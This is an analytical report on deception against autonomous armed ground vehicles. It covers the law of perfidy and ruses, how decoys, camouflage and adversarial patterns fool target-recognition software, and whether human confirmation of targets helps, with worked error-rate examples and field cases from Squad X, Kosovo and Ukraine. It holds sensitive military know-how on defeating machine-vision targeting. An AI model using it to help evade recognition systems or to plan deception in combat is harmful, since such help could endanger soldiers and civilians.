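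This wording is hard to apply to robots. Read literally, the ban covers killing, injuring or capturing an adversary, and a fighter disguised as a farmer who blows up an uncrewed vehicle has done none of these. He may still have broken other rules. Article 38 bans improper use of the red cross and similar emblems even if no one is hurt, and Article 44 requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while attacking or preparing to attack.

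Making civilians look like fighters is the reverse of perfidy, and Article 51 covers part of it. It forbids a side to direct the movements of civilians to shield its military objectives or operations. It also provides that one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians, so an army whose robot attacks civilians because of enemy deception cannot excuse the attack simply by citing the enemy's violation.

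The table applies these rules to five tricks and gives the error each is likely to cause in an armed vehicle that searches for targets by itself.

| Trick | Under Additional Protocol I | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| An inflatable tank in a field | Lawful ruse | The vehicle fires at a false target |
| A real tank under a camouflage net | Lawful ruse | The vehicle misses a real target |
| Soldiers dress as farmers to get close to enemy troops and kill them | Perfidy | The vehicle holds its fire against real enemies |
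| Soldiers fake a surrender and shoot the troops who come to accept it | Perfidy | The vehicle holds its fire against real enemies |
| Soldiers force civilians to drive in their column as a shield | Forbidden use of civilians | The vehicle fires at innocent targets |

Confirmation before firing can only catch errors that would otherwise lead to a shot. It can help with the inflatable tank and the civilian drivers, but not with the camouflaged tank or the false farmers, because these raise no alert. The argument for confirmation therefore largely does not cover perfidy, the trick that the law condemns most strongly. Perfidy still matters indirectly, because fighters who pose as farmers make real farmers look more suspicious.

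Article 50 of the Protocol also requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Under Article 52, an attacker in doubt must presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not contributing to military action. This rule would seem to cover a tractor or a bus. Neither presumption protects an object merely because it may be an imitation tank. The rules on doubt therefore reflect the distinction between the two harms, since they let an army risk firing at a decoy but not at a person who may be a civilian.

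Under this default, as with a weapon that needs permission to fire, uncertainty means that nobody fires. But the articles do not define doubt numerically, so a score of 0.87 from the recognition software does not settle whether doubt remains. A score that was reliable last month may also mean little once the enemy has learned to imitate the features that raise it.

The treaty does not bind every army. According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025, but the United States had signed it without ratifying it. The basic ban on attacking civilians still binds the United States as customary law.

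### Reading intentions

Applying the rule of doubt requires a definition of a civilian, and the law defines civilians mostly by exclusion. According to the ICRC's *Civilian person*, a civilian in a war between states is anyone who neither belongs to the armed forces nor takes part in a *levée en masse*, a spontaneous armed uprising of inhabitants against an invader. In a civil war, a civilian is anyone outside the state's forces and the organised armed groups. Sharkey, in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), argues that programmers cannot turn such a definition into code. Even with perfect sensors, he argues, a machine would lack the battlefield awareness and common sense that soldiers use when the definition is not enough.

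The philosopher Marcello Guarini and the cognitive scientist Paul Bello argue in *Robotic Warfare* (2012) that telling fighters from civilians often means working out what people intend, which people do partly by drawing on their own emotions. Human Rights Watch uses their argument in *Losing Humanity* (2012) and adds the example of a frightened mother who runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier can recognise her fear and the children's game, while a machine may see two armed figures and a third running towards them.

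This would explain why deception is so dangerous for machines. A disguise copies appearances, so software that relies only on appearances can't detect a good enough copy. A person can also consider what someone would be doing there, so the enemy has to make the disguise fit the situation too, which is harder.

People often draw a stronger conclusion from Guarini and Bello than the two drew themselves. They said in 2012 that "until much more progress is made" nobody should be too hopeful about robots in places full of civilians. Wood, who works on military ethics at the Hamburg University of Technology and rejects the general objection to autonomous weapons, notes that they did not say machines could never satisfy the law. Engineers have made a good deal of progress since 2012, at least in recognising objects.

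Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, makes the most detailed argument about intentions. He grants that existing systems could already tell a tank from civilian cars and trucks, but focuses on surrender. The signals vary between countries and kinds of unit, so he thinks recognising a surrender means recognising several intentions at once. The soldiers must intend to stop fighting and put themselves under the enemy's control. They must also intend the enemy to notice this, and intend to make it so plain that failing to notice would be unreasonable. Because of perfidy, an observer may also have to tell a real intention from a fake one. Sparrow warns that troops facing a weapon that could not tell the difference would "surrender" whenever it had them in its sights and start fighting again once it moved on.

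Wood replies that the law requires much less. Article 41 protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so the soldier must make his intention clear, and nobody has to infer it. Dropping a rifle and raising both hands is a visible pattern that a machine can learn, and the makers of some South Korean sentry guns have reportedly claimed for years that their weapons recognise signs of surrender. The protection ends if the soldier commits a hostile act, which is often visible too.

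Wood seems to have the stronger argument about honest surrenders. A simple rule to hold fire when hands go up, and to resume only after a hostile act, would protect people who mean to surrender without requiring the vehicle to infer what they are thinking. It would also let some people who fake surrender escape, but that is a military loss, and an army can accept more risks of this kind when nobody is aboard the vehicle. Sparrow is right that spoofing is a problem, but it mainly reduces the robot's usefulness. The rule does less for the mother and her children, who have not surrendered and are not trying to signal anything.

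Wood argues that neither soldiers nor machines should fire on a person without a uniform until that person acts violently. Software can often establish whether someone is armed and where the weapon is pointing. He concedes that this makes it hard to spot lookouts, people who direct mortar fire by mobile phone and people who lay roadside bombs. He says a cautious system would treat them as civilians until it had conclusive evidence. The enemy can exploit this caution, but not to trick the system into killing innocent people.

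Wood argues more broadly that the law judges attacks, and that a weapon known to make some mistakes can still be the right choice. He imagines a command post with five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone. An armed drone would kill the soldiers but also three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. On his reading, an attacker who may lawfully use the bomb may also use the drone, and will normally be obliged to choose it over the bomb.

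The comparison depends on knowing roughly how often the drone will be wrong, and deception makes that harder to know. An enemy who found out about the mops could hand out more of them. Error rates from a test range are measured without an enemy trying to change them, so a commander who relies on them against a clever opponent may be making a much worse choice than he expects. Wood accepts that less predictable systems should be used less. An enemy who keeps inventing tricks makes every system less predictable, so Wood's own principle gives some support to a human check.

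The case for human confirmation depends partly on how well the machine must perform, and people disagree about that. The roboticist Ronald Arkin (2014), in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, asks whether robots could follow the law as well as human soldiers do without having a human's full moral faculties. Sparrow calls this the standard of actual soldiers in the field, who are sometimes careless. A stricter standard is what people may reasonably expect of a careful soldier, and the strictest is near perfection. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths should accept a robot once it does better than real soldiers, but someone who thinks each protected person has a right not to be attacked will probably want a stricter standard, and may want a human check even when the machine performs well on average.

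Sparrow also gives a reason for checking *each* target, although he is discussing the limits of human permission and does not recommend such checks. If a robot asks for help only when its software is unsure, it will not ask about a man it has wrongly classified as not surrendering. Good deception produces confident mistakes like this, and under that scheme those errors would not reach the operator. Asking about every target avoids the problem, but Sparrow thinks the time and radio traffic required would sacrifice many of the benefits of autonomy.

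### What a second look is worth

When the enemy uses decoys, a human may have to pick out the real targets from a larger number of false ones flagged by the software. In an invented example, a valley contains 20 tanks, 60 decoys and 20 civilian vehicles. The software flags 90 per cent of the tanks, 70 per cent of the decoys and 5 per cent of the civilian vehicles, which comes to 18 tanks, 42 decoys and 1 civilian vehicle. Only 18 of the 61 flagged objects, or about 30 per cent, are real targets. Without the decoys, the same software with the same error rates would have flagged 19 objects, and about 95 per cent of them would have been tanks.

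Now an operator examines each flagged object and passes 90 per cent of the tanks, 40 per cent of the decoys and 20 per cent of the civilian vehicles. If the operator's mistakes are independent of the software's, the expected number of shots at each kind of object is the number flagged multiplied by the operator's pass rate. The results are averages over many such valleys, so they include fractions of a vehicle.

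| Who decides | Tanks | Decoys | Civilian vehicles | Share of shots at tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 18 | 42 | 1 | 30% |
| Software, then an independent operator | 16.2 | 16.8 | 0.2 | 49% |
| Software, then an operator who passes 95% of everything | 17.1 | 39.9 | 0.95 | 30% |
| Software, then an operator fooled by the same objects | 16.2 | 24 | 1 | 39% |

The independent operator prevents about 25 wasted shots but lets roughly two real tanks escape. If a wasted shot does half as much harm as destroying a tank does good, firing is worthwhile only when the chance that the target is real exceeds 33 per cent. Under that assumption, the operator's check turns a net loss into a net gain. It also cuts the expected number of civilian vehicles hit from 1 to 0.2. If the operator approves nearly everything, the share of real targets among those fired on stays at 30 per cent, even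 though a human has formally confirmed every shot.

The operator in the last row is no more gullible than the independent one. If shown every vehicle and decoy in the valley, both would wrongly accept 40 per cent of the decoys and 20 per cent of the civilian vehicles, which is 24 decoys and 4 civilian vehicles. But here the 24 decoys are all among the 42 that fooled the software, perhaps because they are the best made, and the 4 civilian vehicles include the one that the software flagged. The share of shots at real tanks therefore rises only to 39 per cent, and the check doesn't save the civilian vehicle. Testing the operator and the software separately would not reveal the difference between these operators. Testers would have to measure how often the operator accepts objects that have already fooled the software.

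The case for human confirmation therefore depends more on the human's errors being independent, or nearly independent, of the machine's than on the human being more accurate. If an operator has the same pass rates as the software (90, 70 and 5 per cent) but makes unrelated mistakes, the share of shots at real tanks still rises from 30 to about 35 per cent.

The risk to civilians grows if the enemy imitates them. Suppose the fighters start using the villagers' trucks, and the software then flags 50 per cent of civilian vehicles instead of 5 per cent, or 10 of the 20. The independent operator would approve 2 of those as targets, and the one who approves 95 per cent of everything would approve 9 or 10. This assumes that the deception fools only the software. If the operator also starts to see the trucks as hostile, much of the protection is lost.

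Operators find it hard to judge a target independently when they look through the vehicle's own camera at a picture already marked with a box and the word "tank". In 2006, Draper and colleagues recommended displays that let operators assess the situation independently and also show the reasons behind any automatic classification. They also warned that limited bandwidth and sensor coverage can leave a remote operator with a "keyhole" view. A display could ask for the operator's opinion before revealing the label, though that takes time. This would not help if enemy malware had altered the information before it reached both the operator and the machine, as Kott and Stump fear.

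Other sensors could also provide an independent check. Wood suggests combining cameras with radar, acoustic sensors and thermal imaging. A decoy that fools a camera may well look wrong on radar, so a second sensor might identify an inflatable tank as well as a soldier could, and faster, at least until the enemy adds metal foil to imitate a real tank's radar reflection. More sensors will help less with a man carrying a long tool across a field, because the tool may look like a weapon on both radar and camera. An operator could save him by knowing things the sensors don't measure, such as that it is harvest time and that people in the valley walk to their fields at dawn.

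## How does deception fool the vehicle's target recognition?

Some deceptions keep the sensor from recording enough of the target, while others lead the software to a wrong conclusion from an accurate recording. When a real tank is under a good camouflage net, the picture may contain too little of the tank for any software to find. With a plywood decoy, the camera accurately records a tank's outline and paint, but the software wrongly concludes that there is a tank in the field. A sharper camera may help against the net, but it does little against the decoy unless it shows the grain of the wood.

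### From picture to score

Ground vehicles often use thermal cameras, which work in darkness because they mostly detect radiation that the target itself gives off. *YOLOatr* (2025), a study of target recognition in thermal images, calls thermal infrared the predominant imaging for ground-based tactical platforms.

The recognition software passes the picture through the layers of a neural network. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges, and later ones to combinations, such as a turret above a row of wheels. The network learns these features during training, which adjusts it until its outputs match the labels on the example images. It therefore uses whatever separated the classes in those examples, which can include the kind of field the tanks happened to stand in.

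For each box it draws, the network produces one raw number per class. A common last step, the softmax function, turns the raw numbers *z* into scores that add up to 1:

score of class *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

If a network with the classes tank, truck and car produces raw numbers of 12, 9 and 9, its score for "tank" is 0.91. Raw numbers of 2, −1 and −1 give the same score, because only the differences between them count. High raw numbers usually mean that the network found many familiar features, and low ones that it found few, but the score does not reflect this. *Revisiting Unknowns* (2026) gives this as the reason why such classifiers are overconfident about objects unlike their training examples. Many detectors score each class separately, which avoids this flaw, but a good copy of a tank still has the features that raise the "tank" score.

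The software also has to choose from a fixed list of classes. If "inflatable tank" isn't on the list, it has to call the object a tank, a truck, a car or background. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of how detectors cope with unfamiliar settings, describes how such systems force unknown objects into known classes. One remedy is to let the software answer "unknown". In *Known Meets Unknown*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) slightly alter the network's internal settings several times and treat disagreement among the resulting answers as a warning. They are trying to correct the unjustifiably high confidence given to unknown objects that resemble a known class, a resemblance that decoy makers work to produce.

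A score is *calibrated* if it matches the chance of being right, so that about 80 per cent of the detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. Engineers can check this against images whose contents they know, and adjust the scores. The adjustment works for scenes like those images but, according to the survey, often fails elsewhere. An enemy can make it fail by adding decoys, without altering any real tanks. Suppose that 100 detections score 0.9 and 90 of them are correct. Enemy decoys then add 90 more detections with the same score. The software still gives each detection a score of 0.9, but only 90 of the 190, or 47 per cent, are now correct.

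Recalibration doesn't restore lost accuracy either. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses a test on foggy street scenes in which recalibration improved the scores, but fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. In another test it discusses, a detector on unfamiliar roads erred mostly by missing objects. An operator who sees only objects above a chosen score would get no sign of those misses.

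### Kinds of deception

| Kind | Example | What the sensor records | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | A tank under a net or a heat-blocking cover | Little that separates the tank from its background | Mainly the sensor |
| Decoy | An inflatable tank, or a heated dummy soldier | A clear tank shape or a warm body | The inference |
| Disruptive pattern | Paint or clothing that upsets a classifier | A clear view of the vehicle or person | The inference |
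| Behaviour outside the training data | A soldier who somersaults towards a guard post | A clear view of a person moving oddly | The inference |
| Misleading context | A real civilian truck in a military column | A true picture of a truck | The inference about what the truck is doing there |

Disruptive patterns are the only kind of deception here that depends on computers. An attacker tunes the pattern against recognition software, but a person still sees a vehicle. *VFACamou* (2026), which presents a design for clothing, reports that existing patterns work less well when a drone's height and viewpoint change, and that people notice them easily. That favours a human check, since a soldier would notice the paint that hides a truck from the software. But this advantage may be temporary. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports vehicle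 patterns that blend into their surroundings and still lower detection, even by software that wasn't used to design them. The method edits flat images and does not model viewpoint or three-dimensional shape, so it's unclear how well the patterns would work on a moving truck.

Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) explain in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* why one pattern may fool many systems. Developers often start from one of a few large public models and retrain a small part of it for their own purpose. Weaknesses in the rest of the model probably survive, and an enemy can download the same public model to look for them. Models that a military develops in secret from its own data should be safer, but they cost more.

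Misleading context can deceive an enemy whose sensors work correctly. Ukrainian crews sometimes fire a real mortar and then replace it with a decoy, an officer told the BBC, so an enemy who located the shot correctly attacks a position that now holds only the decoy. Radio interception can be exploited in the same way. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recalls that his first mission in a command post at Pokrovsk, in January 2025, was to make a fake radio call because the Russians were listening, presumably with receivers that worked well.

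### Marines in a cardboard box

A well-known test of behaviour outside the training data comes from Squad X, a DARPA programme that gave small infantry units robots and sensors. Paul Scharre describes the test in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells his account. Engineers wanted a system that could detect people approaching a squad in a city. For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the system to supply training data. On the seventh, Phil Root of DARPA turned the exercise into a game that any Marine could win by reaching the robot undetected and touching it.

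The system detected none of the eight Marines who took part. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box, and Root could hear them giggling the whole time. Another hid behind a stripped fir tree while moving.

The somersaulting Marines were in plain view of the sensor, but the software failed to recognize them as people. The box did hide two people from the camera. A box approaching a guard post is suspicious in itself, but the software had learned what a walking person looks like, and the box did not match.

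This was a single trial with eight people against software that had six days of data. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do in 2023, and the technology has improved a lot since. The trial also didn't measure how well a human guard would have done with the same video. The speed of the Marines' response is less dated. In about a day, and with no knowledge of neural networks, they found several tricks that worked.

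AFCEA's *AI and Attack Radios Teach DARPA Unexpected Lessons* describes another Squad X experiment, in which drones with AI tried to identify Marines wearing different camouflage uniforms in different surroundings. Some uniforms worked well. Root was most interested in the gigabytes of images, because without them a company that wanted to recognise camouflaged Marines would have to find the uniforms and terrain and repeat the work.

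### Confidently wrong

The US Air Force had a similar failure in 2021, with no enemy trying to deceive the software. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One report, quotes Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official. The experimental software had learned from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. Testers then gave it data from a second sensor, which looked almost straight down for several missiles. The software was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said, but its confidence was 90 per cent.

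An operator who trusted that confidence would expect one target in ten to be wrong, but about three in four would be. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on the technology. These are round figures for one experimental program, so they don't give a general error rate for target recognition. They do show that accuracy can change a lot without a matching change in the confidence score.

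Bad weather can also cut accuracy. According to Pentagon figures published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Military Times, the targeting system Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In conditions such as poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30 per cent of the time.

### Recognition tests in 2026

Newer software still does badly without the right training images. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors for a European defence project. The 3,316 test frames came from 80 videos shot in France and Norway and showed people, civilian cars and military vehicles, sometimes behind trees or in rain. None of the detectors had been trained on military footage, and they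 only had to tell "person" from "vehicle".

The researchers measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when software misses objects, raises false alarms or draws its boxes badly. It is not the percentage of vehicles that the software recognises. The best detector scored 29.3. On small objects seen from the air, no detector reached 10 on a stricter version of the measure. Some of the low scores understate how well the software finds vehicles, because software trained only on civilian vehicles tends to leave a tank's gun barrel outside the box. Even so, the team concluded that training on military images remains crucial. An army that improvises with public models may have trouble recognising targets even without enemy deception.

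Camouflage makes recognition less accurate even when the software has had suitable training. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. Its average precision across the vehicle types was 86.6 on new photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles, but only 56.8 on 303 photographs of camouflaged ones. The score was lowest for vehicles camouflaged with branches and other foliage, at 54.1, followed by those under netting, at 60.4.

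Most of the pictures were close-ups in which the vehicle was still easy to see. The detector mainly had difficulty telling turreted vehicles apart when leaves covered their distinguishing parts. Partial concealment can therefore cause the system to misinterpret what the sensor picks up, as well as hide the vehicle from the sensor, and identification is the step most at risk.

The team then used an image-editing model to paint artificial camouflage onto the training photographs. This raised the score on real camouflage from 56.8 to 69.9, recovering about 44 per cent of the loss. Drawing black bars across the vehicles instead raised it to 62.6, so a good part of the gain came from training on partly hidden objects.

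The results depended on how realistic the generated images were. The editing model drew convincing branches but unconvincing multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised covering rarely seen in public photographs. Training the detector on these camouflage images lowered its average score for that type from 75.4 to 70.9. After the team adapted the editing model with 14 pairs of images, each including a real example, the score rose to 79.8, but the overall result for camouflage was lower than with the unadapted model. Engineers can prepare a detector for camouflage that they can depict accurately. The test set was small, and the team used only one kind of detector.

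### Decoys in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced far more decoys than any trial. BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns* describes thousands of full-scale models on both sides, with decoys making up at least half of some weapon types deployed in Ukraine. One volunteer group makes plywood copies of the M777 howitzer for $500 to $600 each. Russia often attacks them with Lancet drones, which cost about $35,000 each. Pavlo Narozhny, a member of the group, claims that one copy, nicknamed Tolya and repaired with sticky tape and screws, survived at least 14 Lancets, which would have cost Russia about $490,000.

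Russia has also fired larger weapons at decoys. The Kyiv Independent's *Washington Post: Ukraine ‘lures’ Russian missiles with wooden decoys resembling HIMARS* (2022) cites an anonymous Ukrainian official who said that wooden copies of the American rocket launchers drew at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks. In January 2026 a Russian drone hit a mock F-16 at an airfield about 125 miles behind the front, and SOFX reports that the Russian unit itself confirmed it was a decoy. A spokesman for the Ukrainian company Metinvest, which has lost hundreds of its models to Russian fire, said in Ukrinform's *Russia destroyed hundreds of Ukrainian decoy weapons* that "the sooner our decoys are destroyed, the better for us."

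Much of this evidence comes from people who make decoys or whose side uses them, and they count the decoys that were hit. None of these reports includes the number of decoys the enemy looked at and ignored, so they don't give a success rate.

A strike on a decoy doesn't prove that the decoy fooled anyone, either. If destroying a real howitzer is worth fifty times the price of a Lancet (an invented ratio), the rule for wasted shots makes firing worthwhile whenever the chance that the gun is real exceeds 1 in 51. A Russian commander who strongly suspects that the gun is a plywood decoy may therefore sensibly fire anyway. The value of the real gun matters more to that decision than the prices of the decoy and the drone.

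Human operators and planners probably also chose most of these targets. The strikes show that decoys work against armies with drones and satellites, but they are much weaker evidence on whether software is easier to fool than people.

Some recent deception seems aimed at machines. In November 2026 Russian forces were placing dummy soldiers at fake air-defence positions along roads in occupied territory, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026). UNN's *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ, щоб обдурити українські дрони* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the purpose as distracting drones that use machine vision. Russia has also painted trucks in bold stripes like those on First World War ships. Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* reports that the stripes could hide vehicles from Ukrainian drones, but that AI experts expect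 any vivid pattern to work only briefly. Once engineers have pictures of striped trucks, they can train recognition models on them.

Brüggmann (2026), in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*, reports that China is sending Russia more and more inflatable models to lure Ukrainian drones. In the air, decoys already make up a large share of what defenders see. Of 5,059 long-range drones Russia launched in February 2026, about 37 per cent were not armed Shaheds, and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, says most of those were decoys.

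### Other sensors, other angles, more time

Engineers have a strong reply to much of this. Recognition has improved greatly since 2002, when the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* found that robots had essentially no perception beyond 60 to 80 metres, apart from some limited demonstrations. More importantly, a vehicle doesn't have to rely on a single picture from one camera.

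Camouflage that matches the colour of a hedge may not match its temperature or the way its leaves reflect light. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes using these differences to detect camouflaged targets with three sensors on a drone. One sensor measures heat, another compares many narrow bands of near-infrared light to help distinguish materials, and the third measures polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate, which varies with the surface reflecting them. The team collected 3,726 sets of images of camouflaged targets, including metal and plastic tanks, and used four-fifths for training and the rest for testing.

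Each of the three sensors made different errors. The thermal camera missed a metal tank, because bare metal gives off little heat radiation and reflects its surroundings. The near-infrared camera falsely detected plastic tanks in woodland. The software therefore accepted a target only if at least two sensors detected it, or if one did so with very high confidence. Combining the sensors this way gave an average precision of 82.7, compared with 77.2 for the best single sensor. The processing took 16 milliseconds on a computer small enough for the drone.

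The improvement came mainly from finding more targets. The share of targets the system found rose from 62 per cent with the best single sensor to 70 per cent with the extra sensors, while the share of its detections that were correct fell from 92 to 90 per cent. On this evidence, extra sensors helped more against concealment than against false alarms. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the software had already been trained on plastic tanks of that kind. A plastic tank of a new design might fool it more often.

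Compared with a single sensor, a majority vote among three accepts poor decoys less often and good decoys more often. If each sensor accepts an object with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, at least two accept it with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A painted board that deceives each sensor 10 per cent of the time therefore passes the vote about 3 per cent of the time, while a decoy that deceives each sensor 90 per cent of the time passes it 97 per cent of the time.

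Decoy makers are already working on several signatures at once. The BBC describes Russian dummies with heating wire under their jackets, and models that imitate engine heat, radio traffic or a tank's radar reflection. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence think tank, describes copies of the M777 howitzer on robotic platforms, with solar-powered heaters for the barrel and launchers that imitate the smoke of firing. Britain began sending Ukraine lifelike flat-pack models after Russian surveillance became able to distinguish ordinary inflatables from real equipment, according to Euromaidan Press' *The Times: UK sends Ukraine “Ikea-style” flat-packed decoys to mislead Russians*. Better sensors still help, because they force the enemy to pay for heaters and motors. But even if these additions made a $600 decoy howitzer ten times as expensive, it would still cost far less than a Lancet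 drone.

Moving the camera is a cheaper check. A flat cut-out looks wrong from the side, and Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukraine’s decoy tanks trick Russian forces* points out that some rough replicas that mislead a distant drone are unlikely to deceive a close observer. Viewing a target from different angles also weakens many of the patterns that cause classifier errors. A ground vehicle can usually get these views most safely with a small drone like the one at Fort Knox.

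Watching for longer helps the software deal with odd behaviour. It may have no category for a somersaulting Marine or a walking box, but it can detect that something has crossed 300 metres of open ground towards the vehicle. An early Squad X robot combined such clues in 2019. According to C4ISRNET, it showed the operator the motion it had detected, a still image and any weapon as its reasons for identifying a threat. The drawback is more alerts, since deer and blowing tarpaulins also move.

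Many decoys also become less convincing over time, such as a howitzer that never fires or a tank with no crew and no tracks behind it. The Snake Island Institute lists behaviour analysis and database checks among the countermeasures in use. A record of earlier strikes might have raised doubts about a gun that had already taken 13 Lancets. The institute still judges that decoy recognition cannot yet be fully automated and that people remain decisive. This assessment of the current contest is not based on a measured comparison.

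Misleading context is the hardest case for all these methods. Radar, heat and a second camera angle will all confirm that a civilian truck is a truck, but the open question is whether the driver is delivering shells or vegetables, or whether somebody has forced him to join the column. Large models that interpret a whole scene might help, and Liezenga and colleagues name models that combine vision and language as a direction for future work. Until tests show that such models work against deliberate deception, the best evidence may be what the driver does when he stops and opens the back of the truck. That can take many minutes, which an armed vehicle within range of enemy fire may not have.

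## Do human operators see through deception better than machines?

An operator knows the situation and can guess at the enemy's motives, and so can grow suspicious when a target's behaviour makes no sense. If the doubt persists, the operator can ask for another look, for example by calling a unit that recently drove past. Operators can also notice when two sources disagree. If an enemy feeds a drone false satellite positions, its operator may see a river on the camera where the map shows a car park.

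The argument for having a human confirm every target depends on people detecting deception better than the machine, or at least making different mistakes. But a soldier who could recognize a deception in a quiet office may not manage it in fifteen seconds under fire, and engineers can build some of the same reasoning into software. Very few experiments have tested people and software against the same live opponent.

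### Nine feints in a simulated city

RAID was a DARPA programme to predict what an enemy would do next in a city battle. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two rounds of wargames played in an Army combat simulator in 2005. The friendly side had 18 teams of four soldiers and five Stryker armoured vehicles. Five experienced wargamers played the enemy, with 20 teams of three armed with rifles and rocket-propelled grenades. The friendly commander might have to protect four buildings, or rescue a downed aircrew and then withdraw. Each game lasted about two hours and paused every 15 minutes to give the commander a new forecast of the next 30 minutes.

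The forecasts came from the RAID software in half the games and from a staff of two operations experts and two intelligence experts in the other half. The same commander played each scenario both ways, several days apart, from identical starting positions. The organisers did not reveal to the enemy players which opponent they faced, and the players said afterwards that they couldn't tell.

Part of the software looked for deception, partly by estimating what the enemy would give up to make a misleading move and what it would gain if the move worked. This is a crude version of the reasoning about motive that people are supposed to do better than machines.

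The enemy players attempted nine feints, moves meant to mislead the friendly side about where the real effort lay. The software identified four and the human staff three. Ownby and Kott write that this is "not a statistically significant difference", and it is far from one. If each faced all nine feints, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true detection rate is about 14 to 79 per cent for the software and about 7 to 70 per cent for the staff. Two equally skilled detectors would differ by at least one feint in about four out of five experiments of this size.

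The score is also harder to use because the software and the staff worked in different games, and the paper doesn't make clear whether each faced nine feints or nine was the total. It also doesn't report false alarms, and a staff officer who called every movement a feint would have caught them all. For target confirmation, the most useful thing to know would be whether people catch the feints that software misses. If both had watched the same nine feints, adding the staff's three catches to the software's four could have raised the total to seven, or not raised it at all if the software had already caught those three.

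The battle was also unusual in that both sides knew the position, strength and movement of every unit, "much like a chess game". Neither side could hide a team or set out a decoy, so they could deceive each other only about their intentions. An operator confirming a target has a different problem, because the object itself may be fake. DARPA planned to cut the initial intelligence to about a quarter in the next phase, which would have been a fairer test.

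RAID did better on other measures. Its forecasts of enemy positions were about half as far off as the staff's, and commanders scored higher with it in 11 of 18 paired games, though if the two were equally good, the software would do at least that well about one time in four. These figures come from the programme that built the software. Even so, the RAID results do not seem to support a human advantage, since four experienced people with complete information caught only three feints.

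### How often people misidentify things

People make serious identification errors even when no one is trying to fool them. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in daylight to identify them, mistook them for Iraqi Hinds and shot both down, killing 26 people. The pilots did not expect friendly helicopters there. In the Gulf War of 1991, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in action, or about 24 per cent. That share was high partly because Iraqi forces killed so few Americans, and it can't show how often troops misidentified targets, because nobody counted the correct identifications.

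Tests have measured how often people identify targets correctly, though seldom with trained gunners. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In five practice rounds, with clear pictures and no time limit, people got an average of 2.65 right, or 53 per cent, where guessing would get 50. Cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who were presumably better motivated than people filling in an online survey, later got 77 per cent on the same test, still missing almost one in four under easy conditions.

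Soldiers did better with real weapons at Fort Carson in 2020. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports that four crews, each fighting seven live-fire engagements through a robot, reached the qualifying score in 23 of the 28. The least experienced crew accounted for four of the five failures because it was slow to identify and destroy targets. The scoring rewards speed, as it does for ordinary tank crews, so crews that train this way learn to recognise targets quickly but get little practice at questioning whether a target is real.

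Noticing an object and identifying it seem to be quite different skills. Barnes, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments*, review an experiment in which people supervised robots in a 1/35-scale model of an Iraqi city. Operators working manually spotted a possibly significant object and stopped the robot 37 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the automated version. People and software together were better at interpreting the object and choosing a response than either alone, except when the operator was busy. Human analysts also beat the software in the Pentagon's Maven figures. People seem to have been better at identifying objects under ordinary conditions, at least compared with the software of those years.

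### Decoys in Kosovo

In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed Yugoslav forces for 78 days, mostly from above 15,000 feet to stay clear of air defences. Yugoslav troops made decoy artillery pieces out of logs and old truck wheels, and a decoy missile launcher out of the metal-lined paper used for milk cartons. They also stretched plastic sheeting across a river, upstream of a real bridge, to imitate a bridge, and aircraft bombed the fake bridge repeatedly.

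How often this worked is still uncertain. That September, General Wesley Clark presented a NATO review of 181 reported strikes on tanks. It confirmed 93, attributed 19 to repeated hits on the same vehicle and 9 to decoys, and could not confirm the other 60. In 2000 *Newsweek* reported that an unpublished Air Force study had found only 14 destroyed tanks. The 9 decoy strikes are 5 per cent of the 181, which is probably a minimum, because some of the 60 unconfirmed strikes may have hit decoys that Yugoslav soldiers later cleared away.

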